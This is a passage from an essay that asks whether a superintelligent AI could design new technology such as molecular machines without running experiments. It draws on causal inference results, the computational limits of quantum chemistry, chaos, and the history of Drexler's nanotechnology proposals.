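Einstein had a similar advantage. When he developed general relativity, he was working from Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which other people had tested in many experiments. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, treats general relativity as a discovery made when observational data were scarce. He argues that compressing data cannot explain such a discovery, and that language models cannot generate new explanatory hypotheses. This is a position paper and its verdict on language models is open to challenge, but the historical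 case supports the part of Yudkowsky's view that a good theorist can go a long way on few new observations. The people in *That Alien Message* also draw on others' experiments. They build their molecular machines in the aliens' world only after reading a few of the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

Once the laws are known, the remaining dispute is over facts about particular systems. An AI may know the quantum mechanics of silicon perfectly and still be unable to predict how a given block of silicon will conduct electricity, even with enough time to do the calculation, because it doesn't know which impurities the block contains. The missing facts may amount to very few bits. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits takes about 52 bits to specify, and reading every book in the world would not give an AI any of them. If a person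 chose the password, habits and favourite words would help the AI guess it.

However intelligent a system is, it can recover an unknown fact only if that fact has left a trace in something the system can observe. Astronomers can determine a distant star's composition from its light, without going there. The manufacturer's records may show the impurities in a block of silicon.

### Why watching may not reveal what an action will do

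Plentiful, relevant data can still leave open the one thing a system needs to know before it acts. Suppose half the batches at a glue factory contain an additive. Of those, 80 per cent set hard, compared with 20 per cent of the other batches. The manager wants to know what would happen if every batch contained the additive.

One explanation is that the additive hardens the glue. Another is that the additive does nothing and the temperature of the vat, which nobody recorded, makes the difference. Under this explanation, two workers each make half the batches. One always uses the additive and keeps her vat hot, while the other does neither. Hot vats produce hard glue 80 per cent of the time and cold vats 20 per cent.

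| Batches that set hard | If the additive hardens glue | If heat hardens glue |
|---|---|---|
| Among batches that happened to contain the additive | 80% | 80% |
| Among batches that happened not to | 20% | 20% |
| If the manager puts the additive in every batch | 80% | 50% |
| If the manager bans the additive | 20% | 50% |

The two explanations predict the same records. Records of a million more batches would pin down the 80 and the 20 more precisely but give no evidence about which explanation is right, and a more intelligent manager could not settle the question by studying the old records for longer. The manager could learn more from a small test in which both workers use the additive and change nothing else. If the explanations start out equally likely, about two dozen test batches would typically bring the odds to a hundred to one or better.

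A system can still plan while both explanations remain open. If it gives them equal weight, it should expect 65 per cent of batches to set hard when all of them contain the additive. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a general version of this approach, in which a planner keeps probabilities for the current state of the world and for how the world may have changed. Its main result is that the method preserves a mathematical property that makes ordinary planning under uncertainty tractable. Planning this way does not establish whether the true figure at the factory is 80 or 50 per cent.

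The ambiguity also affects anyone who tries to predict an AI by watching it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two models of the world that an AI might have formed from the same data. When an outside intervention fixes one of the variables, the two models support opposite decisions. An observer who has seen the AI only in ordinary conditions cannot tell which decision it will make.

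### What Richens and Everitt prove

The glue records concern one change to one factory. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind asked what a system must know to cope with a large range of changes. These changes are outside interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount, or choosing at random among several such changes. The system knows which change has occurred but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, the gap between a system's average result and that of the best possible choice.

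They prove that a system with no regret under all these changes must have learned the causal structure of its surroundings. More exactly, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer who knew the system's choices under every change could work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects the outcome. If the system has a little regret, the observer can work out an approximate causal model, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, they prove that a system with an accurate causal model can find good choices under all the changes.

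A simplified form of their method works on the glue. Suppose an agent wins a pound for correctly betting whether a batch will set hard or stay soft. It is told that the batch has received the additive with probability q, and has otherwise been spoiled so that it stays soft. If the additive really makes 80 per cent of batches hard, the chance of a hard batch is 0.8 times q. An agent that bets optimally switches from "soft" to "hard" when q passes 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 times 0.625 is one half. An agent that attributes the hardening to the heat would not prefer "hard" at any value of q. An observer can therefore infer how large an effect the agent thinks the additive has from the value of q at which it switches.

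An agent that wrongly estimated the effect at 75 per cent would switch at about 66.7 per cent. It would bet badly only when q lay between the two switching points, and its chance of winning would be at most about 7 percentage points below the best available. So a small error in the causal model reduces the chance of winning only slightly, as the theorem for small regret implies.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. She cannot treat people at random to see what happens. To keep making good decisions across a wide range of such moves, she must know roughly how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge, however its developers built or trained it.

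The theorem implies a strict requirement for ability without practice, because a system that lacks the causal model cannot be reliable across the full range of changes. Earlier work on causality showed that observation alone almost always leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. If the training data do not determine the causal model, and the system has no further assumptions to go on, greater intelligence will not let it acquire the model. This fits the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted positions very accurately but had not learned the force.

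But the result concerns what a competent agent knows, not how it learned it, so the system may not have to run the experiments itself. The doctor may have learned from textbooks, and a language model's training text contains reports of millions of interventions that people have carried out. The theorem also requires competence under a very large set of changes, and a system that needs to succeed in one new domain may need only a small part of the causal model. Finally, the proofs cover only problems in which the agent's decision does not alter its surroundings, such as making a prediction or a bet. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do alter their surroundings, as anyone building a machine must, but they do not prove this.

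### What can take the place of a new experiment

Old records sometimes contain an unplanned experiment. If the worker with the hot vat fell ill for a month, and her replacement used the additive in a cold one, that month's batches would show whether the additive works. Richens and Everitt point out that even incomplete data from a changed domain can help. If an outside event alters one variable and the usual frequency of a second then changes, the first must influence the second. A superintelligence could search the world's records for such accidents far more thoroughly than people have, and this may be one of the more realistic ways for it to need fewer trials.

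Assumptions can also replace data. Causes come before their effects, so a reliable record of timing would rule out the idea that hard glue causes the additive, though it would not rule out the hot vat. Assumptions about the form of a relationship can sometimes show which of two variables is the cause, even when the frequencies alone cannot.

Liu and colleagues measured how much data one simple assumption saves, namely that space is continuous. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into bins, so their network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. After training on 20 billion tokens, its internal map of space matched the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In a simpler test with a point oscillating along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the data needed for a map of given quality grew faster than the number of bins. By their formula, sixteen times as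 many bins required about 25 times as much data. A network that receives continuous numbers instead of bins needs no data to learn the map, because its inputs already contain it.

That assumption happens to be true of space. A false one would have reduced the data needed by just as much but led to wrong outputs, and the training examples might not have revealed the mistake.

A system can also use experiments from one place to predict results in another, if it knows how the two differ. Suppose a different glue factory has properly tested its additive and found that it gives hard glue in 90 per cent of batches on dry days and 60 per cent on damp ones. Two thirds of the days there are dry, so the overall figure is 80 per cent. At a planned factory, only a fifth of the days will be dry. Before that factory makes any glue, the system can predict a figure of 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60, or 66 per cent.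 This assumes that humidity is the only relevant difference. If the new factory buys a resin that reacts with the additive, the prediction could be badly wrong, and the old factory's results would contain no sign of the problem.

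## What can be calculated when the laws are known

A system that knows the right laws and every fact about its materials still has to work out what follows from them. The Schrödinger equation, which physicists have had since 1926, describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei. In principle it determines nearly everything about ordinary matter, including how strong a material is, what colour it is and what it will react with, but no computer can solve it exactly for a useful piece of material.

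### Why electrons are expensive

Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others. An exact description therefore needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, one electron takes 1,000 numbers to describe. Two take a million, since the second can be at any of 1,000 points for each position of the first. Each additional electron multiplies the count by 1,000, so a computer would need a thousand times as much memory to handle one more. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and take 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

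Chemists can store the information more efficiently and get nearly exact answers for small molecules. The time their usual method takes grows with about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long.

For anything bigger, most physicists use density functional theory. It replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one term in its energy formula, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtle ways electrons avoid each other. Physicists have to approximate this term, and running the computer longer doesn't remove the resulting error.

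### The band gap

In a second essay from 2023, titotal, the physicist who criticised the falling-apple claim, gives an example from his own field. He asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1 per cent. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

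He compares two approximations, LDA and GW. LDA is faster. It treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. GW handles the repulsion between electrons more accurately, but its computing time grows with the fourth power. He supposes that LDA takes one minute on a 128-core computer for 100 outer electrons, about as many as ten atoms of a simple oxide have.

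| Outer electrons | Cheap method (cube) | More accurate method (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | nearly 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The table leaves out differences in how efficiently real programs run, so only the growth in computing time is meaningful. A computer a thousand times faster would let the method that needs less computation handle ten times as many electrons in the same time, and the accurate method fewer than six times as many.

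The faster method often gives less than half the true gap, and even GW, the more accurate one, misses the target. In a 2006 comparison that titotal reproduces, a quick version of GW was off by 20 per cent or more for some materials, and the full version was off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. He concludes that the methods of 2023 could not guarantee 1 per cent accuracy, however long they ran. He also questions how anyone could be sure that a superintelligence would find better methods, since there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. Nobody knows where that limit is. The fourth-power scaling applies to a particular method, and the problem itself may or may not allow a faster one.

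### Learning the missing term

Machine learning has since produced a more accurate approximation that takes less computation. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that approximates the unknown term in density functional theory. Microsoft trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which came from slow, nearly exact calculations. On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best established method in the paper's comparison. Skala's computing time grows with the cube of the system's size, while that method's grows with at least the fourth power.

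Chemists usually aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole, because small errors in energy have large effects. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five. In the test set of varied reaction barriers, Skala's average error was 1.75 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to a factor of about nineteen.

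It is also less accurate on kinds of molecule missing from its training data. One test involves calculating the energy needed to pull each of 200 small molecules apart into atoms. On 183 of them, the average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole, within the chemists' target. The usual accurate method cannot describe the behaviour of the electrons in the other 17 well, so Luise and colleagues had no training data for such cases. The average error over all 200 was 1.23, so it must have been about 4.6 on those 17.

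Skala learned only from atoms and molecules, but other researchers have run it unchanged on crystals (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*). For thirteen forms of ice, its average error in the energy that holds the crystal together was 1.16 kilojoules per mole, or less than 0.3 kilocalories. In another set of solids, it consistently put the atoms too close together.

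Its band gaps for 15 materials were off by 0.43 electronvolts on average, much better than common methods that need little computation and about as good as widely used ones that need a lot. That is impressive for a network that had not been trained on solids, but it is far from titotal's 1 per cent. An LED designed to be green needs a gap of about 2.3 electronvolts, and it would be red if the true gap were 0.43 lower or blue if it were 0.43 higher. Pototschnig and colleagues also took the positions of the atoms from experiments, which a designer could not do for a material that nobody has made.

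Calculations can also be inaccurate for familiar substances such as water. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Skala functional had an average error of 1.255 kilocalories per mole across 100 varied reactions. The error was 5.44 for the relative energies of eight arrangements of six water molecules, compared with 6.10 for a much older and simpler formula.

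Building in facts that physicists have proved about the exact term can make a learned method more dependable. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) takes this approach because accurate data are much harder to get for solids than for molecules. According to the paper, an earlier learned functional, DM21, scored well on molecules but was hard to use in practice, partly because its accuracy did not carry over well to other systems.

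A system can also be new to a model because it is larger than those the model was trained on. *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (2026) trained a model on repeating cells of up to nine atoms and tested it on cells of 10 to 24. The average error per atom rose from 0.254 to 0.414 thousandths of a hartree, a unit equal to about 627 kilocalories per mole. This is a mild loss of accuracy for such a large increase in size. The error across a 20-atom cell would still be about 5 kilocalories per mole, although much of it may cancel when a designer compares two similar structures. These errors are measured against ordinary density functional theory, so they don't include any error in the theory itself.

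### Skipping the electrons

To predict how a material bends or breaks, a designer must simulate many atoms over millions of tiny time steps. Density functional theory is usually too slow for this. Atomic force models leave out the electrons and are trained on earlier calculations to predict the forces between atoms.

*Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder, 2026) tested 26 of these models on zirconia, a ceramic. Under an electron microscope, two joined grains of zirconia can pull apart, and the neck between them thins to a wire one atom thick. The researchers calculated the forces in solid blocks, surfaces, particles, necks and wires, and compared the models' predictions with the results. They corrected for fixed differences in how the models count energy but did not train the models further.

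The best model's typical force error was about 0.2 electronvolts per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), above the usual targets for a reliable simulation. Its largest errors were in the necks and wires. The elements and the laws were the same in every shape, but the models had been trained mostly on regular crystals, where each atom has many more neighbours than an atom in a wire.

Training a model more on one shape made it better at that shape and often worse at the others. Training on a mixture of shapes reduced the errors on all of them. Zanineli and colleagues calculated the extra examples without making any zirconia, so this kind of learning can happen entirely inside a computer. It needs reference calculations that are correct for the new shapes and practical to run.

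A good average score may also hide errors in the property a designer cares about. The best models for forces were not always the best for stiffness, vibrations or the pulling apart of the neck. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) likewise found that models with small errors in energy and shape did not always predict accurately how well a material conducts heat. The top-ranked model may also change with the range of conditions.

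### Chaos and pinball

Better algorithms might reduce the computing power that many of these calculations need, but they cannot supply measurements that nobody can make. Heninger (2023) explains this problem in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He imagines a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gap between any two is 5 centimetres.

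Two balls on parallel paths, a hair's breadth apart, hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2, or five. Every further bounce multiplies it by five again:

error after n bounces ≥ 5^n × starting error

If the starting error is the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, enough for one ball to hit the centre of a disc that the other misses. Under quantum mechanics, measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would make its speed less certain, so Heninger puts the limit of prediction at twelve bounces for any intelligence.

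Measuring the ball's position more precisely extends the prediction by only a few bounces. Errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so a measurement a thousand times better adds about four bounces (5^4 = 625). Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. If she improved that precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, she could predict only twelve.

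Weather has the same property. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that detailed forecasts become less accurate than the historical average for the place after about ten days. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) describes simulations in which tiny errors grow in areas of rising, moist air and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Averages often remain predictable, so we can forecast that July will be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably (Heninger and Johnson, 2023).

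### Choosing what to predict

A designer does not have to predict everything, because she chooses what to build. Heninger describes how professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce around among the discs. They catch it on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that this undermines the argument, since limits on predicting the ball do not limit the score. The commenter also pointed out that fast control can make up for poor prediction. A pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough, and fusion reactors use fast corrections to hold plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

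Suppose a camera measures the position of Heninger's ball to a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet corrects its path after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre between corrections but no further, so the ball can keep bouncing as long as the power lasts. If the magnet acts only after every fourth bounce, the error reaches 6 centimetres and the ball is lost. According to AI Impacts, corrections must in general arrive faster than the errors grow and act on the same quantities. Cloud seeding gives people some influence over the weather, but *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) notes that they would have to adjust it daily.

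A self-correcting machine can therefore work on its first run even if nobody could have predicted that run in detail, because it gets feedback while it operates. The designer must still know in advance which way each correction will push. If she has wired the magnet backwards, each correction will push the ball further from its target, and faster corrections will make the machine lose the ball sooner.

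She can also leave a margin for errors in her calculations. Suppose a molecule could react at either of two sites, and only one is useful. If the calculated barriers differ by 1 kilocalorie per mole and that difference could be wrong by 3, she cannot tell which site will react faster. If she finds another molecule in which the useful site's barrier is lower by 10, that site would still react more than 100,000 times as fast as the other, even with an error of 3.

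Stiff, slow-moving parts help in a similar way. If the forces on them are too weak to make or break chemical bonds, a designer can treat the atoms roughly as balls on springs and avoid most of the quantum calculation. Eric Drexler's proposed molecular machines are stiff for related reasons.

To use a margin well, she needs to know how wrong her simulator is likely to be. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) suggests that she can learn some of this in advance. In a test on 10,000 materials, researchers trained a program on cases where an atomic force model had failed. Given one new failure and one success, the program picked out the failure about 90 per cent of the time. With a different force model, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. Both models failed more often on materials with large repeating cells or heavy elements, so a designer could avoid those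 where possible.

Searching through many designs can turn up more false positives than working designs, though. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 works, and a simulator passes all of those that work and one in 1,000 of those that don't. From a million candidates it will pass ten that work and about a thousand that don't, so the first one she builds has about a 1 per cent chance of working. Luise and colleagues write that present screening methods often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. She could keep only the candidates that pass by a wide margin, but there may not be any.

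A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made effective planning impossible, it would rule out human planning too. On this view, we don't know how much regularity remains undiscovered, and we have no good reason to assume there is little. Skala is modest evidence for this, since people had spent about sixty years designing such formulas by hand and a neural network found a better one that needs less computation. Quantum computers may eventually help too, and titotal thinks they could make some quantum chemistry problems much easier. None of this shows that a shortcut exists for any particular problem.

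Choosing a predictable design works best when many designs would meet the goal and exceeding the requirement does no harm. A shelf that must hold 50 kilograms can be built to hold 200, so a 30 per cent error in the calculation won't matter. A green LED can't have this kind of safety margin, because its band gap must be neither too wide nor too narrow. Its maker can look for a material whose gap has already been measured, but she may have to make samples if she needs a new material or one with several exact properties at once.

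The choice also disappears when the task concerns a particular thing that already exists. A farmer who needs to know whether it will rain on his field in six weeks cannot pick a less chaotic atmosphere, though he might be able to build a greenhouse if he only wants to keep the rain off. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that a good AI planner would likewise produce plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. But such a plan has to exist, and every step has to be predictable or correctable. If one step depends on a catalyst whose electrons behave like those in Skala's 17 difficult molecules, the planner must avoid the catalyst or test it.

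## Designing molecular machines without a trial run

Molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's main example, is the hardest test of planning without trials. People who argue about it often treat three questions as one: whether such machines are physically possible, whether anyone could design one from present knowledge, and whether the first one built would work.

The history of rockets shows that people can know a machine is possible long before they know how to build it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations for travelling into space by rocket. By his equation, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second must weigh about eight times as much at the start as at the end to gain the 9.4 kilometres a second needed to reach orbit. Physics allows such a rocket, but nobody in 1903 could have designed one from the equation. Soviet engineers launched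 Sputnik in 1957, on a type of rocket that had crashed on its first test flight that May. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) suggests that the leading proposals for molecular machines may belong to the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's calculations.

### Calculating what nobody can build

Those proposals come from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that the ability to design proteins would open a path to machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), developed methods for analysing machines with moving parts on the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). It became the basis of his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

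Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it into place, which he calls mechanosynthesis. Small devices would make small parts, larger devices would join those parts, and a factory the size of a desk could build many products, including more factories. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the idea, reports his claim that a system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. It also said it did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the proposed applications.

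In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated lower bounds by choosing designs he could analyse with known physics, even where better ones probably existed, and making cautious assumptions about them. For example, his computers work by sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to analyse in 1992 than electric currents at that scale. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Drexler and a colleague calculated four years later that another kind of computer would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they were less cautious in that analysis.

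Heat provides a simple example of how a lower bound works. At room temperature every part of a machine jiggles, and a tool tip strays from its position by a typical distance of

√(kT / s)

where kT is a measure of heat energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and s is the stiffness of the tool. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the distance is 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the tip will be more than halfway to the next atom about one time in 7,000. If the tool is twice as stiff, this happens less than one time in ten million. A designer can therefore put a limit on this kind of error without knowing the tool's exact shape, as long as she can show that it is stiff enough.

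She would still not know whether the molecule will bond to the right spot, or whether it will let go of the tool.

### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought these problems were fatal. In 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes the "magic fingers" passage in its account of the dispute.

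*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men. Drexler protested that he had never proposed machines with fingers that grip individual atoms. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to bring the whole molecule to the right place. Enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already work this way. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he wrote that they work in water and that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

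Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the reacting molecules together and keep them away from everything else. If the conditions gave the wrong product, the designer would have to choose other conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but mostly not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

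Smalley did not show that molecular assemblers are impossible. A machine can guide molecules into place, as ribosomes do, and his claim that precise chemistry needs water found little support. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the claim. This is only Drexler's account, and scientists who stayed silent did not necessarily agree with him. But Smalley, in his last letter, offered an analogy with falling in love when he needed a proof.

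But the length of his list matters a great deal to a designer, because she can work around a reaction that fails if she has a thousand reliable ones to choose from, and probably can't if she has three. Drexler's advice to choose other conditions also works only if she finds out that the first ones are wrong, either by experiment or by calculation, within the accuracy of her methods. Drexler himself did not promise success in a single step, and wrote that building a nanofactory would take a "multistage systems engineering effort", in which people developed the parts and made them work together.

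### Cells as an existence proof

Yudkowsky and Soares base their own case that molecular machines are possible on living things, some of which are already tiny factories that copy themselves. Algae a thousandth of a millimetre wide run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day, and their ribosomes make whatever protein their genetic instructions specify.

The If Anyone Builds It page also argues that evolution left a lot of room for improvement. Evolution works by small accidental changes, most of which must be useful immediately to spread. If an improvement needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, and its descendants will mostly lose the combination. An engineer could add all five together. The nerve that controls a giraffe's throat runs down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up,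 about fifteen feet in all, because the layout made sense in fish and evolution never rewired it.

Proteins keep their folded shapes mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This makes it easier for mutations to turn one protein into another useful one, but it limits how strong proteins can be. Engineers do not have to accept this tradeoff, because their materials do not need to mutate well.

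Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Richard Feynman, the physicist whose 1959 lecture inspired Drexler. Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide, allowing 100 atoms for each bit. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses about 50. Feynman had the physics right, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, a memory card more than sixty years later still stores about 6,000 times less in the same volume.

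Even sceptics accept much of this. The physicist titotal, who doubts that Drexler's factories will ever work, thinks it more than 95 per cent likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but gives self-copying factories made of diamond-like material at most a 10 per cent chance. Another researcher, with a doctorate in a relevant field, points out that ribosomes prove only that a molecular machine can join small molecules mechanically. Nature has no example of a stiff, fast version that works in a vacuum. The researcher roughly guesses that such a version has an even chance of being possible, and a 5 to 25 per cent chance of also making a wide range of goods quickly and cheaply.

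The case for some powerful molecular technology is therefore good, but it weakens as the design moves away from biology. The existence of algae is stronger evidence for the feasibility of a modified alga than for that of a dry machine made of diamond.

Cells are also poor evidence that a designer could succeed without trials, because they are the product of billions of years of trials in which some organisms survived and others died. An intelligent designer could need far fewer failures than evolution did, as aircraft engineers did compared with the evolution of birds, but still need thousands.

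In 1998 the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas published a design for an artificial red blood cell, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to show how far biology may be from the limit of what is physically possible. The cell is a hollow sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, with a diamond or corundum wall that Freitas calculated could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours.

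Freitas's design has a hundredfold margin on the strength of the wall, but the If Anyone Builds It page concedes that his exact design might not work, because an early idea for something so new and complex is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". This counts against the idea that the first one built would work, though it doesn't weaken the argument that better blood cells are possible, since a later design might succeed.

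### What the 2006 review could not predict

The US Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, random motion brings the parts together and they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they freeze. The committee concluded that the method works for materials and for devices of moderate complexity, then considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals.

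It found that simple self-assembly has trouble with large numbers of parts because nothing corrects the mistakes. Suppose each part joins correctly 9,999 times in 10,000. A device with 1,000 parts then has about a 90 per cent chance of coming out perfect. With 100,000 parts, the chance is about one in 22,000. Cells and factories deal with this problem by throwing out bad parts and correcting errors as they go. Complex machines are therefore possible, but their designer has to get both the machine and its error correction right.

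Committee members thought Drexler's arguments used accepted science but found them difficult to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. They wrote that a chemist can calculate that a structure would be stable if it existed, but this "does not tell one how to build it". They concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or the best line of research for getting there. They recommended funding experiments that would test the theory and guide the long-term work.

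The review leaves open whether such machines are possible, but concludes fairly clearly that nobody could design them yet. Chemists can calculate much more now than they could when it was published twenty years ago. But faster computers don't address the committee's main complaint, which was that too few people had tried to make anything.

### The attempt to build with diamond

Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler's collaborator on low-heat computers, did set out to build something. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 2023 titotal went through the project's publications and found about a dozen peer-reviewed papers,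 all theory or simulation.

One paper describes simulations of a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, set the pair down and pull away. The tool was stable on its own, but two tools would fuse if they touched, and picking up hydrogen atoms from a neighbouring tool could also spoil one. Pressing the pair on to the diamond was easy because it released about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and the atoms tended to come with it because the system had less energy that way. In simulations of the whole movement, the better of two tools left the pair behind only one time in five, and the other never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the better tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

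Anyone who wanted to build the tool would need to know which simulation was right. The tool would have to place each pair correctly 99.93 per cent of the time to have an even chance of placing 1,000 in a row without a mistake. A tool that succeeds one time in five would probably fail on the first pair.

Only one team attempted experiments for the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate and then agreed to test them. In 2008 his group began work on diamond with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely fine tip. After ten months they had a few poor images of the surface and had not placed any atoms.

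The tip caused much of the trouble. It works only if the atoms at its end are in the right arrangement, and that arrangement keeps changing. On silicon, researchers can restore it by pressing the tip gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group gave up on diamond and turned to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch.

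Almost nothing on the subject seems to have been published after 2013, according to titotal. Moriarty told him in 2023 that nobody had yet used such tips to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. Work on flat surfaces had gone further. Scientists connected with an Australian quantum computing project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon, according to the National Research Council, but the process was slow and very difficult. Biological molecules have been easier to work with, and chemists can now fold DNA into boxes and other shapes.

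Freitas and Merkle's project had less money than they wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger effort could do. It is better evidence of the kind of problem theorists overlook. Their simulations covered the tool and the diamond but not how to keep a microscope tip in good condition.

A superintelligence that had read the microscopists' papers and thought carefully about how they repair their tips could perhaps have chosen silicon from the start. Researchers already knew that diamond is harder than silicon, and Moriarty had warned in 2004 that a good tip takes "a lot of time and patience". But the superintelligence could not have learned from reading whether somebody in Nottingham had contaminated a sample that morning.

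Enthusiasts have been much better at judging which technologies physics permits than at predicting when they will arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and he reported that Drexler had earlier estimated about 2015.

### The argument over one shot

One critic of *AGI Ruin* argues that even a superintelligence could not build a new kind of self-copying molecular machine on its first attempt, but takes no position on whether such machines are possible. The critic says a very intelligent system can learn from much less data than people need, but it still needs some, and nobody has data on how the parts of such a machine would behave. The AI would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed.

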